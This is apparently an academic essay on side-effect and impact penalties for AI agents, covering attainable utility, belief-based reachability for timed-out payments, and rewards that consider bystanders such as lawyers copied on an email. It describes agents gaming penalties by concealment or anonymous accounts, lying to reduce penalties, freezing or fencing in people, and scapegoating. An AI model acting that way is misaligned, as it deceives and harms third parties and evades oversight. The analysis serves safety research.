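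The general result assumes that each state always looks the same to the evaluator. If training then produces a policy that isn't the best one, that policy makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real results to improve the evaluator's impression, or both. The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the agent's surroundings, a condition Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. A penalty based on the logs an operator happens to see would probably create the same incentive.

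### A history never happens twice

If the penalty depends on the agent's history, the agent can't so easily get rid of a message it has sent, because the history includes the act of sending it. Unfortunately, the history also includes every other act. It only gets longer, so the agent can never return to an earlier one.

Suppose that at each step an agent can do nothing, look up an exchange rate, or pay out a company's savings, and that each action always gets the same reply. A job of T steps then has 3^T possible histories, and a third of them begin with doing nothing. If the agent starts by looking up the exchange rate, it can't complete any of those histories, because its own begins with a lookup. The relative reachability penalty for the lookup is therefore 1/3, and the penalty for paying out the savings is also 1/3 for the same reason.

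The penalty also falls steeply with time. By the tenth step, the agent can complete only one in 3^9 (19,683) of the original histories, and any action rules out a third of those that remain. Looking up an exchange rate at the first step therefore incurs 19,683 times the penalty of paying out the savings at the tenth.

The designer could fix this by treating two histories as the same when their differences no longer matter, but that reintroduces states. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that a state usually has to capture everything about the past that helps to predict the future. If "the future" means what the agent will observe, then looking up the exchange rate and doing nothing may correctly count as the same history. But sending a message that the agent never hears about again would also count as the same as doing nothing.

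### Scoring only what comes after the plan

Attainable utility can use histories without asking whether the agent could return to one. Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed such a version in 2018 in a post under the name TurnTrout. In this version, a goal u is a function that gives a score between 0 and 1 to a stretch of actions and observations. For a history h that ends with an action, attainable utility is

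Q_u(h) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected score that u gives to the next m steps, counting from the last action in h

The agent's model of the world supplies the probabilities, and these depend on the whole history. The score depends only on the new stretch. For a plan with several actions, the penalty for one action a is

Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |E[Q_u(h_inaction)] − E[Q_u(h_action)]|

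The sum runs over all goals that a computer could evaluate, and ℓ(u) is the length of a program that evaluates u, so simpler goals get more weight. In h_inaction, the agent follows its plan until just before action a, then does nothing until the plan would have ended. In h_action, it also takes action a before doing nothing. E averages over what the agent may observe in the meantime.

If the agent waits at least one step after a, both histories end with the same idle step, and u scores only what follows. The lookup therefore has no penalty if it changes nothing later, even though the two histories differ. Paying out the savings has a large penalty, because the agent can no longer do well at any goal that requires money.

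Turner then divides the penalty by N times the penalty of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, where N is a budget. The task is worth at most 1, so the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. Nobody could compute a sum over every computable goal, so a real agent would need a short list of goals, like the auxiliary rewards in *Conservative Agency*.

### Effects that leave no later trace

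This penalty is zero for any change to the outside world, however large, that does not alter the probability of any later observation, no matter what the agent does next.

1. While the agent waits for its plan to end, it sees the same things with the same probabilities as if it had not taken the action.
2. After the wait, any policy also leads to the same observations with the same probabilities.
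3. Since u scores only actions and observations, each policy earns the same expected score in both cases. The best policy does too, so Q_u is the same.
4. This is true for every u, so every term in the sum is zero.

The sum already includes every computable goal, so adding more goals doesn't help. It leaves out a goal such as "the supplier has not been misled" because that goal isn't a function of anything the agent observes.

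One commenter on the post raised this with the example of an agent playing Go online against a particular person. The agent secretly and permanently replaces that person with a program, but the screen still shows the person's name. The agent can no longer beat its original opponent, but no goal defined on the later screens reflects this. Turner replied that the goal should require a check on who is playing. The commenter answered that the name on the screen was the check, and that the agent's action had made it unreliable.

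Turner also defines an *immediate* term and penalizes the agent by whichever of the two is larger. The long-term term measures effects from the end of the plan, while the immediate term measures them from one step after the action, so it includes effects that fade before the plan ends. If a payment shows as "pending" for an hour and the plan lasts a day, only the immediate term can count that hour. If nothing the agent could observe from the next step onwards has changed, the immediate term is also zero.

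A designer could start scoring at the action itself, so that the agent's request and the reply both count. The immediate term would then be positive for every message, because some goals give a high score to any record containing the word "send". But other goals give a high score to records containing a lookup, so the harmless query would again be penalized. The size of the penalty would depend on what the agent typed and the reply it got, but still not on the recipient's situation.

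The reference action must also have a visible effect. If its penalty is zero, Turner's rule puts every action over budget, so the agent does nothing. This would happen to an email agent if its designer chose sending a message that nobody answers as the reference action.

### When somebody finds out

Turner expects most actions to affect later observations because people react to what the agent does. The strongest reaction is to switch the agent off. A switched-off agent observes nothing more and scores zero on every goal, so even a small change in the chance of shutdown changes every attainable utility. Suppose the weights on the goals add up to 1 and every goal would otherwise be fully attainable. If the budget is the penalty of one reference action, and that penalty is 0.001, the agent will refuse anything that raises the chance of shutdown by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

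To strengthen the effect, Turner suggests that operators commit not to switch the agent off during its period of operation unless they see it behave badly or the agent reports that its reference action has stopped working. Shutdown would then depend mainly on whether people dislike what they find.

This could also make the agent useless. Another reader objected that almost any action other than the familiar reference action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case it could take only the reference action. Turner did not think the 2018 formula was the best possible, and expected that others could relax it without making it unsafe.

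The greater difficulty for external effects is that the penalty depends on the chance of discovery. Turner acknowledges that the agent might still do small, bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would find out. Suppose an agent can send either of two emails. One reminds a customer of a bill they have already paid, and has a one in two chance of leading to a complaint. The other makes a false accusation against a stranger from an anonymous account, and has a one in a thousand chance of being traced to the agent and leading to a complaint. If a complaint has the same consequences for the agent in both cases, the penalty for the reminder is 500 times the penalty for the accusation. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed its agents in their systems, so the real cases give little reason to expect reliable discovery.

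An agent can also lower this penalty by making discovery less likely. Turner lists concealment among the ways of gaming the measure, and proposes a test called *intent verification*, which gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would. The test would probably penalize an agent for deleting the log after sending an email, because deleting the log doesn't advance the task. It wouldn't penalize an agent for using an anonymous account from the start, because sending the email advances the task whichever account it uses.

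Measuring what people can attain, instead of what the agent can, may lead to the same problem. In the discussion of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), John Wentworth asked whether such a penalty should preserve what people can really attain or what they expect to attain. He argued that preserving their expectations "leads directly to deceit". Turner agreed that this was a problem and gave the example of an AI that distracts someone who is about to realise they are driving towards a cliff, because the realisation would lower their estimate of what they can attain. He added that the formal definitions were not yet good enough for an explicit objective.

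### Reachability from a belief

An agent that has sent a message and received no reply can still be almost certain that the recipient has it. A penalty that depends on the agent's belief can therefore include effects that leave no later trace, provided the agent's model includes them. In the file and message example, the agent knows that it has sent the message even if the screen doesn't show it. It can then no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty for sending is 0.5, as it was with the full state.

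For an uncertain agent, reachability becomes

R(b; G) = the highest probability, over all policies, that the world enters the set of states G, starting from a state drawn from the belief b

A policy can depend only on what the agent has seen and done. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially this definition, with a known starting state. When the agent always sees the state, R reduces to the earlier formula with γ = 1.

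Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice. A payment request times out with probability 0.1, and when it does, the payment has still gone through with probability 0.5. The agent cannot check whether it went through, and a retry always succeeds. The target G is that the agent has finished the job and the payee has received exactly one payment. If G didn't require the job to be finished, an agent that paid twice would also count as successful, because the payee had received exactly one payment before the second arrived.

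After a timeout, the agent has to update its belief using the standard rule, which is given in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The new probability of a state is the chance of arriving there and seeing what the agent saw, divided by the total chance of seeing it. Here the chance of a timeout with the invoice paid is 0.05 and the chance of any timeout is 0.1, so the agent's new probability that the invoice was paid is 0.5.

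After a timeout, the agent can retry, which is right if the first request failed, or stop, which is right if it succeeded. Either choice works with probability 0.5, so the reachability of G is 0.5. Before the agent sends anything, the reachability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

A reliable read-back or an idempotency key raises both numbers to 1, because the agent can then retry without risking a second payment.

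### Lost knowledge and lost options

After the timeout, the agent could still get the invoice paid exactly once in either case if someone told it what had happened. A designer can separate this loss of knowledge from a loss of options by also calculating how well the agent would do if it could see the state.

A stricter measure requires the agent to know that it has succeeded. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, call this *belief-reachability*, meaning that the world enters a target state and the agent is certain at that moment which state it is in. For the invoice, the three measures give different answers:

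| Best chance that the payee gets exactly one payment | Before sending | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the true state | 1 | 1 |
| The agent acts on its belief | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The agent acts on its belief and must end up certain | 0.9 | 0 |

With a reliable read-back or a key, all six numbers are 1.

The same timeout can also reduce what the agent can actually achieve. Suppose the user cancels the order, so the goal is now to end with the invoice unpaid. Before sending the payment, the agent could achieve this with certainty. After the timeout, its chance is 0.5. A read-back would show whether the payment went through, but it wouldn't help, because the agent can't take back a completed payment. To improve its chances, the agent would need a refund or some other way of getting the money back.

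It seems sensible to penalize an agent for both lost knowledge and lost options, since a duplicate payment affects the payee in the same way whether or not ignorance caused it. But the designer should record the two losses separately. A high penalty for lost knowledge suggests that the service needs a status query, while a high penalty for lost options suggests that the agent should have asked before acting.

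Belief-based reachability can guide decisions about retrying if the designer includes the right targets. After the timeout, stopping and retrying without a key are equally likely to result in exactly one payment. But stopping is certain to avoid a double payment, while retrying without a key has only a 0.5 chance of avoiding one. If avoiding a double payment is a target, the penalty on it is therefore 0.5 for a retry without a key and 0 for a retry with one, so an agent trying to get the invoice paid has a reason to use the key. No formula based on the agent's own record can give the correct penalty in both hidden cases, but this one ranks the choices correctly.

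The designer also has to decide whether to penalize the agent for bad luck. Before the agent sends the first request, the reachability of exactly one payment is 0.95. It rises to 1 after a success message and falls to 0.5 after a timeout, so the average stays at 0.95. Turner's formula averages over outcomes before measuring the change, and an analogous penalty here would be zero. Relative reachability ignores gains, so its penalty would be 0.45 after a timeout and zero after a success, or 0.045 on average. Averaging first would let an agent risk other people's options without penalty, as long as the gains and losses balanced.

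### Computing the best probability

An algorithm can find the best policy for the invoice problem instantly, but no algorithm can do so for every problem with hidden states. If the agent always sees the state, computing the best probability of reaching a target takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. That computation becomes *undecidable* when some of the state is hidden and there is no deadline, so no program can get it right in every case, however long it runs.

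Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can always approximate the best probability, even to within 1/3. It is undecidable whether that probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even for problems where one of the two must be true. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon extend undecidability to a broad class of problems in which the agent has no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about the state.

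The two papers by Asadi and colleagues list how the difficulty depends on the question:

| Question about a target | Any policy | Policies with a fixed amount of memory | Any policy, if the agent sometimes learns the exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach it with certainty? | Exponential time | NP-complete | Exponential time |
| Can the agent get as close to certainty as it likes? | Undecidable | NP-complete | Exponential time |
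| What is the best probability? | Undecidable | ETR-complete | Exponential time, to any chosen precision |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

The difference between the first two questions matters for late requests. In an example from the 2024 paper, an agent that sees nothing can either wait or commit. Each wait has some chance of moving the world into a state where committing succeeds, and committing too early fails permanently. By waiting longer before it commits, the agent can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to 1, and if it waits for ever it never succeeds. An agent without a key faces much the same choice when a payment request may arrive after any length of time.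 R is therefore the limit of what policies can achieve, and there may be no single best policy.

Most jobs have a deadline, which makes these results less discouraging for agents. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Discounting also helps, because when γ is below 1, distant steps count for so little that an algorithm can approximate the answer to any precision. But Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that even then, it is undecidable whether a policy exists that meets a given standard.

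Some kinds of ignorance are also easier to handle than others. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate reachability without a deadline if the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state. Once the agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. This condition can hold when the hidden fact never changes, such as which of two customers with the same name is asking for help. An ambiguous timeout violates it, because an agent that knew an invoice was unpaid no longer knows whether it is paid after its request times out.

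The last column of the table instead requires that whenever the world enters a state, there is some chance that the agent learns exactly which state it is. An occasional but complete bank statement might satisfy this if the state covers only the payment, but not if it also includes what the payee's clerk thinks of the payer.

### Where the probabilities come from

The invoice example assumed the figure of 0.5, but a real agent would have to estimate it. Suppose the true probability that a timed-out payment has gone through is q. If the agent knows q, its best chance of success after a timeout is max(q, 1 − q). If it believes that q is 0.1 when it is really 0.9, it will retry, expecting to succeed with probability 0.9 but actually succeeding with probability 0.1, so the small penalty it calculates for the timeout will be wrong.

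The agent can't correct this from its own records. One payment in ten times out and every retry succeeds, whatever q is, so a million payments would fit q = 0.1 and q = 0.9 equally well. Somebody has to supply evidence from the other side of the connection. The payment service could publish how often timed-out requests take effect, or the operator could compare the agent's records with a year of bank statements. A simulation such as LIMBO would teach the agent only the probabilities chosen by whoever designed the simulation.

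The model has to include both the agent's own actions and what Boutilier and colleagues call *exogenous events*, which the agent doesn't control, such as mail arriving while an office robot is elsewhere. For an invoice, these include network delays, a colleague paying the same bill by hand, and the payee returning the money. A complete model specifies how likely each event is in each hidden state, how it changes the state, and what the agent would see. Boutilier and colleagues note that experts in operations research often build such models by hand and leave out features they consider irrelevant. That judgement is risky for a side-effect penalty, because a side effect may well be something that nobody thought relevant to the task.

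With a sufficiently capable agent, designers might not need to build a model by hand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible at a large enough set of goals about hidden states must already contain a good estimate of the hidden probabilities. The proof also shows how to extract that estimate. To apply the method to payments, a designer would offer the agent a choice between two goals. The agent achieves the first if at most k of the next 20 timed-out requests went through, and the second if more than k did. The value of k at which the agent switches goals roughly reveals its estimate of q.

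The proof shows that an agent that doesn't know q would fail at some of the goals, but it doesn't explain how the agent could have learned q. It also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out the irreversible effects that reachability penalties are mainly meant to discourage. Cifuentes adds that an agent may achieve a goal about hidden states without knowing that it has, and that goals defined on observations don't require knowledge of the hidden world. A designer can avoid the need for a model of the hidden world by defining the penalty on observations, but then the agent is again not penalized for sending the unseen message.

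Even when the agent has a good model, letting it calculate its own penalty may be unwise, because the agent may discount evidence that its target is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did. For payments, the operator could instead calculate the penalty from a separate model fitted to the bank's records. The operator has no comparable records for an email to a stranger, so any probability it assigns to the recipient's reaction is largely a guess.

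## What if the effect is on what other people believe or do?

How a stranger reacts to an email depends largely on what it leads them to believe. Suppose a shop owner in a dispute with her landlord tells her assistant, an AI agent, to get quotes from three lawyers, Ruiz, Holt and Novak. The assistant sends one email with all three addresses in the "To" field, so each lawyer learns about the other two. Ruiz works at Holt's firm but is secretly preparing to open her own practice, and the assistant used her address at the new practice. Holt notices the address, and the firm dismisses Ruiz.

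### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic effect as a change in what people or other agents know or believe, caused by a sequence of actions. It is an *epistemic side effect* if the agent's objective did not explicitly specify it. Only true beliefs count as knowledge, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds if something they believe stops being true.

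An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by changing something without telling them. Novak might wrongly conclude from the shared thread that the owner cares only about price. If the owner then hires Holt and the assistant doesn't tell Novak, Novak will still believe the job is open. The assistant can also cause ignorance. If it closes the temporary mailbox it wrote from, the lawyers no longer know how to reach the owner.

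Holt's discovery is a true belief that does harm. Klassen and colleagues describe a virtual assistant that correctly tells someone the mall is open. The person, unaware that there is a pandemic, goes there and gets infected. That person is harmed by their own true belief, whereas Ruiz loses her job because of what Holt learns. As with the email to Rob Pike, checking the facts beforehand would not have helped.

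McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. That makes the effects harder to predict and detect. The assistant could easily have noticed that it was showing each lawyer two other addresses, but it had no way of knowing what one of them would mean to Holt.

### The agent's options as a proxy for ours

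The penalty Turner defined on histories in 2018 measures changes in what the agent can achieve. Turner uses this as a proxy for what people can achieve, which seemed too complicated to formalise directly. The proxy is reasonable when the agent and the people around it depend on the same things. If an agent breaks the only vase or spends a company's savings, nobody else can use them either.

The proxy fails for Ruiz because the attainable-utility penalty is about the same whether or not she loses her job. After sending the shared email, the assistant can still get a quote, arrange a meeting and pay a deposit, just as it could after sending three separate emails. Ruiz may withdraw, which would leave the assistant with one fewer quote, but it would lose the same quote if she were on holiday.

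Relative reachability would at least register the email if the state included what Holt knows, but it could register an equally large loss if he had instead learned Novak's office hours.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes another loss that both measures can miss. A bystander may lose influence over which state comes about, even though every state remains possible. To detect this, the researchers measure the bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much information the bystander's next few actions carry about the resulting state. If every action leads to the same state, empowerment is zero.

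The experiments used small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
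|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants behind the 96% figure learned to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the inferred goal. Some of the other losses depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. An assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander, but an inactive one never does, so using the inactive one as the baseline would probably have shown no loss.

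### Rewarding the agent for other people's outcomes

Instead of using a proxy, the designer can include the outcomes of the affected people in the agent's reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term when the agent finishes its task. An agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′ receives

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) while the task continues, and

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′) when it ends.

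Here r is the ordinary task reward. Each V is a *value function*, which gives the total discounted reward someone else can expect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, determine how much the agent's own reward and other people's outcomes count.

In one experiment, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key and then make a box in a factory. There was only one key. The second agent followed a fixed policy, while the first learned from a version of the reward for agents that act at the same time. This version adds a share of the other agent's reward at every step.

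| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. A weight above 1 only transfers 8 points from one agent to the other. This is encouraging for cases like the shared thread, because writing three emails instead of one takes the assistant almost no extra effort.

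This form of the reward also gives the agent credit for helping people, which a side-effect penalty isn't meant to do. A no-harm version avoids this by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing by making them better off. A worst-case version uses only the value function that gives the lowest value. Alamdari and colleagues compare all three in a grid where an agent plays with a doll and leaves it for others. With the basic reward, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. With the worst-case version, it minimises the longest walk anyone must make to reach the doll. With the no-harm version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

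Since the extra term is added only when the agent finishes, an agent that has harmed someone might avoid the penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that an optimal agent will always finish if it loses reward at every step, it doesn't discount the future, and some policy is sure to finish from any state.

### When other people can't see the state

A value function V(s) is enough if everyone can see the state, but the lawyers can't see it. Suppose the owner has hired Holt. If the assistant tells Novak this, Novak drops the matter and loses nothing. Otherwise Novak spends three hours preparing a quote that nobody will read. The job is gone either way, and the outcomes differ only because of what Novak could observe.

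Klassen and colleagues therefore use a *history-state value function*, V(h, s), where h is the sequence of the other person's own observations and actions. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens as a result. In hours of Novak's time, V is 0 if Novak has heard the news and −3 if not. When the agent finishes, its reward now includes

γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s′)]

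where E averages over the value functions the person might have. With a weight of 1, the assistant writes to Novak as long as doing so costs it less than three hours' worth of reward.

Ruiz's case is harder because her loss depends on Holt's history. What Holt knows is a part of the state hidden from her, so her value function needs a model of how he will react to what he reads.

### The kitchen experiments

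The researchers tested the new reward in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to do their own task. The person can't see into closed cupboards or observe the robot's actions. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. The researchers compared the new reward with an unmodified reward and with one that assumed the person could see everything.

In experiments A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and can put them back in either cupboard. It considers the person equally likely to want the utensils or the dishes. In D, the floor is wet and a warning sign stands in the middle of the room. The sign falls over if the robot walks across the middle. In E, the cupboard on the right contains expired food. If the robot leaves its door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired,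 eats it and gets sick.

| Experiment | New reward | Unmodified reward | Reward that assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: the person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: like A, but the person checks only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The numbers are the person's additional losses, and −∞ means the person could not complete their task. With the unmodified reward, the robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is fastest. If it assumes the person can see everything, it puts everything in the right cupboard, which would give such a person the shortest walk. With the new reward, it puts each item back where the person expects it, and loses 4 points by doing so. It also walks around the sign, which loses it 2 points, and closes the cupboard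 door. Experiment E is closest to the lawyers' case because the harm comes from a true belief.

The choice of weight probably affected A, B and C. If the robot puts everything in the right cupboard, the person loses 0 points in A and 1 in B, so the expected loss is 0.5. Klassen and colleagues set α₂ to 4.01, so the robot counts that loss as about 2 points. It would have used the right cupboard if doing so had saved it much more than 2 points. The choice of 4.01 rather than 4 suggests that they picked a value just above a tie. D and E are less sensitive to the weight, since the harm to the person is several times what the robot loses by preventing it.

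The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and calculated the values from them. There was only one person, and the robot could see everything, including the wet floor and the contents of the cupboards. An email assistant is more like the person in the kitchen, who has to act without knowing what is in the cupboards.

The person also never observes the robot, so the history h is empty at the end of the robot's task in all five experiments. The robot affects beliefs by changing what the person will find later, and it never sends a message. The experiments are good evidence that what people can't see matters, but they don't test how the formula depends on h, which is the part an email assistant would need most.

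The formula also doesn't represent beliefs explicitly. Klassen and colleagues point out that it can penalize only the reward a person loses by acting on a false belief, not the belief itself. If Novak keeps believing that the owner is cheap but never acts on it, the assistant receives no penalty.

### Who answers for people's responses?

The assistant sent the email, but Holt's firm chose to dismiss Ruiz. A designer has to decide whether the assistant's penalty should include the dismissal.

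If the penalty counts how other people respond, the assistant can gain by preventing the response. Ideally it would do this by writing to each lawyer separately. But if it has already sent the shared email, it might falsely tell Holt that the address was a mistake, because saving Ruiz's job would improve its score. Researchers call an agent *clingy* if it restrains other people to keep its own penalty down.

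An example in *Be Considerate* shows how this can happen. An agent and a person named Bob both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path goes through Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the agent gives her a weight of 0, it takes the short path. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps Bob out too, so he has to take the longer route.

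If the penalty exempts other people's decisions, the agent can gain by getting other people to act for it. Suppose the shop owner wants to make sure that Ruiz never works for the landlord. An assistant that would be penalized for harming Ruiz directly could deliberately copy Holt into the thread and let the firm do the harm. This is *scapegoating*, and in this case it wouldn't require the agent to lie.

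One reply is to use an inaction baseline, which gives the agent no reason to prevent decisions that people would have made anyway. This doesn't help when people react to something the agent did.

Another reply is that controlling people is itself a large effect, so a broad enough penalty might lead the agent to leave them alone. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant trained only for the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new objective raised it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. This approach seems decent at preventing the agent from freezing or fencing people in, but it is probably weaker against manipulation, because Holt's firm has the same control over whom it employs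 whether or not the assistant exploits it.

Whether the agent interferes also depends on the weights. If Alice and Bob had equal weights of 1 in the garden example, the agent would have no reason to build the fence, because it would lose 50 points and Bob would have to take a detour, while Alice would be spared a loss of only 20. Counting the interests of the person the agent interferes with therefore limits interference, though a large enough harm to someone else would still outweigh those interests.

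Turner's penalty avoids the question of responsibility because it depends on how the agent's options change, not on who changed them. But because it measures only the agent's options, it leaves out Ruiz's loss.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove the motive for scapegoating. It calls part of the state *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One of its examples is people's political beliefs. The proposed method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the agent gains nothing from the effects its actions have through that part.

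In the simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. With the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

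An assistant with this objective would have no reason to copy Holt in to get rid of Ruiz. It might still send a shared email because that takes one call instead of three, and Ruiz would still lose her job. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. In their simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because showing people a topic made them more interested in it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. For effects that take more than one step, the designer can't work out what the score should be from experiments alone, and also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

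The method therefore addresses deliberate manipulation but not carelessness. An agent that values other people's outcomes has a reason to be careful, but it may then start building fences. A designer could combine the two approaches, but it is hard to see how the assistant could value Ruiz keeping her job while gaining nothing from influencing the person who decides that.

### Whose interests count?

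Holt's firm may be glad to learn that Ruiz was planning to leave, and may even think it had a right to know. Klassen and colleagues accept that whether an epistemic side effect is good or bad often depends on perspective, and that a realistic setting would involve many people with conflicting aims.

Small differences in the formula can determine how such conflicts are settled without anyone noticing. Suppose Ruiz and the firm each start at 100 points, and the email lowers her score by 40 and raises the firm's by 40. *Be Considerate* uses a no-harm reward that caps each value function separately at its starting value. With equal probabilities, the average falls from 100 to 80, so the email counts as harmful. Klassen and colleagues suggest a version that caps the average instead. The average stays at 100, so the email counts as harmless. They describe this version for a single person whose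 aims are uncertain, where averaging makes more sense than it does between two people.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to combine interests. The designer can give each person or group a separate weight, give larger weights to those who are worse off, count only the worst-off person, or let the members of a group vote. Counting only the worst-off person would not necessarily help Ruiz. If Novak is at 10 points, the minimum stays at 10 even when Ruiz drops from 100 to 60.

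They also suggest counting people's *options*, meaning the tasks people could start from the final state, instead of measuring how well they would do. This avoids the problem that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, a limitation Alamdari and colleagues listed in 2021. But somebody still has to decide which options to include, and could easily leave out one like keeping a career plan secret until next month.

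### Estimating the interests of strangers

Someone also has to supply the value functions. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observing the environment, running simulations and crowdsourcing, while Klassen and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behavior. An agent can learn a lot this way about people it works with every day, but very little about a lawyer it emails once.

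*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) offers a shortcut: an agent estimates another's interests by imagining itself in the other's place and applying its own rewards. This works only if the two have at least somewhat similar rewards. An email assistant has no job to lose, so applying its own rewards to Ruiz's new situation would reveal no harm.

Language models may be able to do better, since their training data includes a great deal about what people want. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can produce specified beliefs in others without talking to them. A model had to move objects and characters between rooms so that, for example, one character would believe something false about where another was. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although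 its results varied more with the setting than theirs did. Models and people both did better when the goal was a true belief.

The tasks told the model which beliefs to produce and let it control everyone's movements, whereas an assistant would have to notice a belief that nobody had asked it to think about. Ruiz's problem also came mainly from missing information rather than poor reasoning, because nothing in the assistant's instructions showed that she worked with Holt or that her new practice was a secret.

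But the assistant may not need to know that. Suppose one shared thread in 500 makes some recipient lose 1,000 points, and the assistant loses half a point by sending separate emails. With a weight of 1, the expected loss from sharing is 2 points, so the assistant sends separate emails without knowing anything about Ruiz. The worst-case version would be less useful here. Almost any email could conceivably ruin somebody, so the assistant might never write to a stranger.

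A rough average is enough to choose between two ways of doing the same job, but someone still has to come up with the one-in-500 figure.

The estimate is easier when an automatic test can detect the harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models did each other favours that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the share of these favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers also tried an automatic check that told agents about errors their changes had caused and, in one version, identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest this feedback can help agents choose safer ways of doing a favour instead of refusing it, but no such check exists for what Holt does after reading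 an email.

When nobody can estimate the harm in advance, the people affected could claim compensation afterwards, which would give operators a reason to find out what their agents do to strangers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats harm to people who were not party to the delegation as an externality, which liability can correct only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. Tracing it is difficult when the user's instruction, the model and the agent's permissions all contributed, so the operator has to keep a record that links decisions to actions. Ruiz at least has the thread, which shows who wrote to whom, but the person whom an agent reportedly removed from a gym waitlist had no such record.

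## What if the outside world keeps changing and cannot be listed?

An *open world* contains objects and people the agent doesn't know about, changes through causes other than the agent, and has no end date. The shop owner's assistant wrote to three lawyers whose names it knew, but agents also affect people they have never heard of, for example when someone forwards a message or a search engine picks up a post. Colleagues, customers and other companies' software keep changing things independently of the agent. An assistant that looks after a mailbox has no last day on which somebody could add up what it did.

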